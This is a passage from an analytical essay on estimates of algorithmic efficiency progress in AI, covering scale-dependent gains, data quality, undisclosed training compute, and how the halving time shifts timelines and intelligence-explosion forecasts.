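Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by training small models with and without well-known innovations, such as newer ways of encoding word order, normalising signals and adjusting parameters during training. They measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced it by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, they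 reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so this method can exaggerate the total. Including published estimates for other techniques and for better data brought the total to a factor of 76, compared with the 22,000 implied by Epoch's 2024 trend.

Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain comes from scale-dependent improvements, methods that save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. On a graph of loss against training compute, with logarithmic scales and the loss that no model can remove subtracted, an older and a newer method each appear as a line. If the lines are parallel, the newer method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and one number describes the gain. If the newer method's line is steeper, the proportion saved grows as the loss falls.

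In symbols, let the older method's loss be A × C^(−a) and the newer method's B × C^(−b), where C is training compute. To match a run of the newer method with compute C, the older method needs

(A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

times as much compute. When a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. When b is larger, the gain rises with C.

When a method saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, the measured halving time depends on how fast those runs grow. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a run of 10²⁰ operations, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the largest runs grow tenfold every two years, the factor doubles every two years, and a researcher would measure a halving time of 24 months even if nobody had invented anything since. If the largest runs took four years to grow tenfold, the halving time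 would be 48 months. If they stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

The LSTM and the Transformer fit this pattern. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Removing the later improvements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

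The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. A 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues put most extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, assuming developers had been following the earlier rule.

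Together, all the innovations they could account for raised efficiency 3,360-fold. These two changes made up 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. From 2012 to 2023, the total averages 2.1-fold a year, or a halving time of about 11 months. But that rate applies only to developers whose training runs grew along with the frontier. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over roughly a decade might be only 20-fold, less than Moore's law would give.

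The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Someone who measures progress against a much older method can thus report rapid gains that offer nothing new to a developer today. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which would inflate their internal figures very little.

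The exact total is very uncertain. Ho points out in a review for Epoch AI that the calculation extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, since the LSTM runs stopped below about 10¹⁷ operations. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. A more basic concern is that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

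Even so, the experiments cast doubt on the assumption, behind most of the other estimates, that the gain is the same at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this because they lacked the data to test it.

### How much comes from better data

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they mixed model recipes and datasets from different years, using one openly published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's design and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 pair was the OLMo-2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of filtered web text. They trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their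 scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing losses would have been misleading when the models had learned from different text.

At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total reduction over six years is a factor of 44, which implies a halving time of about 13 months. The halving time would be 20 months with better data alone and 38 months with better model recipes alone.

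This is compatible with a large gain from the Transformer, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. The Transformer was the biggest change that Gundlach and colleagues identified, and both studies found modest gains from later changes to model design.

The three-to-one advantage for data may not hold at the frontier. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and benefit greatly from carefully chosen text, while large models can learn from much messier text. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it many times. They also argue that many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs stable and affordable, which a test at 10¹⁹ operations hardly measures.

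If data is a major source of progress, the halving time depends partly on how long developers can keep finding or generating better text. Web text is limited, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text, written by AI models, can make up for the shortage. Ho thinks data quality and scale-dependence both matter, but that data better explains why capabilities rose in the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

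### Training compute that developers keep secret

Most of the observational estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute, because the leading developers seldom publish it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) is a rare account from inside one of these developers. Kaplan, the co-author of the 2020 scaling rule, is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

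If outsiders overestimate the compute behind new models, they will usually underestimate algorithmic progress, because they credit too much of the models' ability to large training runs and too little to better methods and data. For example, if public compute figures are accurate at the start of a two-year comparison and three times too high at the end, a true gain of 10 times a year will look like 5.8. An error that inflates every model's compute by the same factor cancels out.

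Catch-up estimates can have the opposite bias. If outsiders overestimate the compute used by the first model to reach a capability, they will also overestimate how much less compute a later model needed to match it. Kaplan's figures concern models from 2026, so they show that the 2025 estimates were too low only if outsiders had been making the same mistake about earlier models.

Anthropic may also not be typical. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Whitfill warned about this kind of difference between developers. The pace of progress may have changed too. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since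 early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Without knowing each model's training compute, outsiders cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms.

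## How far forecasts move when the halving time changes

Published halving times run from two months to three and a half years. How much that spread matters depends on what else is growing. If a forecast requires effective compute to rise by a fixed distance, the wait is

years = distance / (growth in training compute + algorithmic progress),

with the distance in orders of magnitude and both rates in orders of magnitude per year. Each halving is worth 0.301 orders of magnitude, so a halving time of T months contributes 3.61/T a year.

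### Dates for a fixed target

Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Cotra's forecast at about twelve orders of magnitude. It gives Epoch's figure for growth in training compute as 3.6 times a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it takes to close the gap if compute keeps growing at that rate, if it grows for ten years and then stops, and if it doesn't grow at all.

| Halving time | Algorithms' share of growth | Years, steady compute growth | Years, growth stops after ten | Years, no compute growth |
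|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 months | 17% | 18 | 57 | 106 |
| 16 months | 29% | 15 | 29 | 53 |
| 8 months | 45% | 12 | 14 | 27 |
| 4.6 months | 59% | 9 | 9 | 15 |

While compute keeps growing, making algorithmic progress seven times as fast only halves the wait. When algorithmic progress is slow, it contributes so little of the total growth that even a large error in its rate changes the wait by only a few years. Without compute growth, the wait is proportional to the halving time, and the same error changes it by 90 years.

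The middle case is probably the most realistic for a long forecast, since spending on training runs can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. In this case, a developer with a 4.6-month halving time reaches the target before compute stops growing, while one with a 32-month halving time is still more than five orders of magnitude short at that point.

The amount of effective compute still needed affects the forecast about as much as the growth rate does. With steady compute growth and an 8-month halving time, each order of magnitude of effective compute takes almost exactly a year. Cotra's median requirements for short-horizon and long-horizon neural networks differ by seven orders of magnitude, so choosing between them moves the date by seven years, or by ten years if the halving time is 32 months.

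### Davidson's model with later measurements

A constant-rate formula leaves out AI's contribution to research. Davidson's takeoff model includes it, and in 2025 John Crox, whom Astral Codex Ten names as the author, reran that model with Epoch's newer figures. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms had been improving about threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. Crox put the model's original rate at about 2.5-fold.

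With cautious assumptions, the new growth rates moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox separately changed the starting point, guessing that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had put about six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so this guess implied that full automation would take about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, rather than the original model's 10³⁶. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

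The shorter distance moved the date by about eight years, and the faster growth moved it by five or six. The evidence for the distance is also much weaker. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible for current automation, and conceded that the figure was hard to ground in data. His fast, central and slow scenarios gave dates from 2026 to 2035, and he settled on roughly 2030.

He also had to fit a threefold yearly gain into a model that calculates algorithmic progress from research effort. He left r, the returns to software research, at Davidson's 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. If he had kept Davidson's original 20% growth in research and raised r instead, r would have had to be about 5.5, above the range Davidson considered. Either choice reproduces the same past progress, but the second would make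 progress accelerate far more sharply once AI took over the research.

### The error in Cotra's forecast

Astral Codex Ten argues that algorithmic progress was the main thing Cotra got wrong, and that correcting it alone would have brought her forecast "very close" to what people now expect. Crox's rerun can't confirm this, because it never changes algorithmic progress without also changing other inputs. The blog post also says Epoch's numbers moved Davidson's date to 2030, but the growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034.

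The post's own growth rates support its case better. It attributes to Cotra and Davidson a yearly efficiency factor of 1.3 and total growth in effective compute of 3.6 times a year, which leaves about 2.8 for training compute. Epoch's corresponding figures are 3.0, 10.7 and 3.6. At the original rates, effective compute takes 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Correcting only training compute reduces this to 18 years, correcting only algorithms reduces it to 13, and correcting both reduces it to 12. By this arithmetic, algorithms account for most of the error.

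But this leaves out Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress. With her halving times, every anchor reaches its ceiling by about 2053, close to her median of 2052. If progress keeps its pace until it reaches the ceiling, a faster rate makes early dates more likely but barely moves the median, because the total gain by the 2050s is the same. At a threefold gain per year, her medium-horizon anchor would have reached its thousandfold ceiling by 2026. The claim in Astral Codex Ten is therefore right only if "correcting algorithmic progress" includes raising the ceilings, which Cotra judged separately and with even less data.

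Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving times of algorithms and hardware prices. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the present median. Using a distribution over halving times would have put more weight on early dates and probably drawn attention to how much the forecast depended on those halving times.

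Other inputs to a forecast can outweigh the halving time. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was shorter than any of Cotra's, which by itself would make the forecast dates earlier. But when Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model, the probability of having enough compute for transformative AI was 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, while Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050. The largest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending on the biggest training runs to grow much more slowly than Cotra did. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 had already cost more to train in 2022 than they expected any model to cost by the end of 2024.

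Hadshar also tried lengthening the superforecasters' halving time, to match the adjustment Cotra had made for broader tasks. This didn't significantly change the results, as one would expect from a model with low ceilings and distant dates.

### Whether faster progress would sustain itself

An error in the halving time shifts the date in a timelines forecast, but it can change whether a takeoff forecast includes a software intelligence explosion at all. In Davidson's equation, such an explosion requires r, efficiency growth divided by growth in research inputs, to be greater than 1.

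The central estimate of staff growth at leading AI developers since late 2022 is about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86. Efficiency has to grow at least that fast for r to reach 1, which requires a halving time of 9.7 months or less. The table compares this staff growth with the 20% growth that Davidson used for computer vision research.

| Halving time | Efficiency growth rate | r, inputs growing at 0.86 | r, inputs growing at 0.20 |
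|---|---|---|---|
| 33 months | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 months | 0.52 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 9.7 months | 0.86 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 8.4 months | 0.99 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 4.6 months | 1.81 | 2.1 | 9.0 |

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time implies a strong explosion in the second column and none in the first. The second column is the right one for their figure because its research growth comes from roughly the same field and years. Combining a halving time from the 2010s with staff growth from the 2020s makes r look too low, because it compares slow progress with a later hiring boom. Conversely, r looks too high when recent progress is combined with the slow research growth of the 2010s.

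The threshold also depends on what counts as a research input. If developers' experimental compute counts alongside staff, inputs have grown at a rate of about 1.15 a year, and the threshold falls to a halving time of about 7 months. If the input is research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows about 23% a year, the threshold rises to more than three years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, did the calculation with more care about the uncertainties. The model fixes the numbers of chips and human researchers, so an explosion needs two kinds of improvement. AI has to take over more research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will hold back progress. It also has to use less compute on the tasks it already does, or each task will get less and less of the fixed supply as AI takes on more of them.

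Tadepalli estimated the first kind from METR's time horizons. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At the recent pace, counting only progress that comes from software, the return on research is 3.45, well above the required threshold of 1. The return for the second kind is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

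Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli does not offer this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on input ranges chosen to span a small and noisy literature. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

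This rate mainly measures improvement in the efficiency of inference, the running of finished models, whereas most of the literature measures training efficiency. Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Half the weight in Tadepalli's central rate goes to an estimate based on the prices of downloadable models. In that estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among Epoch's estimates for language models and image classifiers and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' measured gain that does not depend on scale.

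The combined rate corresponds to a halving time of about nine months, but training and inference efficiency can improve at different rates. A developer can spend ten to a hundred times as much on training a smaller model and get one that costs a tenth as much to run. That would look like rapid progress in inference even if training had become no more efficient. The price estimate also uses a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, a different period from the staff figures. As Tadepalli acknowledges, the model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

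### What happens when training runs stop growing

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens with hardware held fixed, but every halving time in use comes from years in which training runs grew enormously. Algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales may make those halving times too short for forecasting such an explosion.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho argues that this makes an explosion less likely than he had thought. But his own estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold yearly gain, is a reason to think an explosion more likely. Most calculations of r for language models used a threefold gain, and replacing it with his would roughly double r if research inputs stayed the same. However, in those calculations all the progress counts as the researchers' work, including any that came from running old ideas at larger scale. In the extreme case, where only scale-independent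 gains count, the 2.6-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found between 2012 and 2023 gives an r of about 0.1 with the recent staff figures.

Ho's conclusion is weaker, because AI researchers might find methods that work well without more compute, and better training data may not depend on scale in the same way. He estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year of automating AI research.

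Davidson agrees that scale-dependence inflates r, but only slightly if AI companies compare their methods as often as he guesses. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports a gain of a little over 3. To find out what would happen with fixed hardware, it should instead use the new methods to train a model with 10²⁵ operations and estimate how many operations the old methods would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵, the relevant gain is 2.5.

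The gain enters r as a logarithm, and in logarithms the correction in this example is about a quarter, enough to reduce an r of 1.07 to about 0.8 and turn a weak explosion into a slowdown. More frequent comparisons would shrink the correction, because compute grows less between them. Davidson's argument also helps little with the public estimates, many of which span a decade and include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would do much to settle the question.

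### Evidence that the rate is changing

Davidson's 2023 model predicted that the halving time would shrink as AI took over research. The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

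The speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, and 1.4-fold when other developers' models were included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

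If compute growth did not speed up, algorithmic progress must account for the whole increase, so its rate must have more than doubled. Suppose training compute had been growing 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, and the halving time was 8 months. Total growth would then be 1.01 orders of magnitude a year. If that total doubled while compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to contribute 1.46 orders of magnitude a year, which is a halving time of about 2.5 months. With the 1.4-fold speed-up in total growth instead, the halving time would be 4.2 months.

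These figures are illustrations, and METR did not measure a halving time. They assume that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that industry-wide starting rates apply to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can check either assumption, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, a constant halving time is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress that extra training compute does not explain. A forecaster who extrapolates the past decade's average would miss most of such a change.

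Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding of faster progress as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He points out that someone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up still has reason to accept the second conclusion. If AI contributed little extra research, and neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up much, then human research must have yielded more than expected, which means r is higher.

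He thinks the finding is evidence against the most extreme form of the compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The finding does not test whether a bottleneck appears only when progress is several times today's pace, or whether new methods depend on larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.
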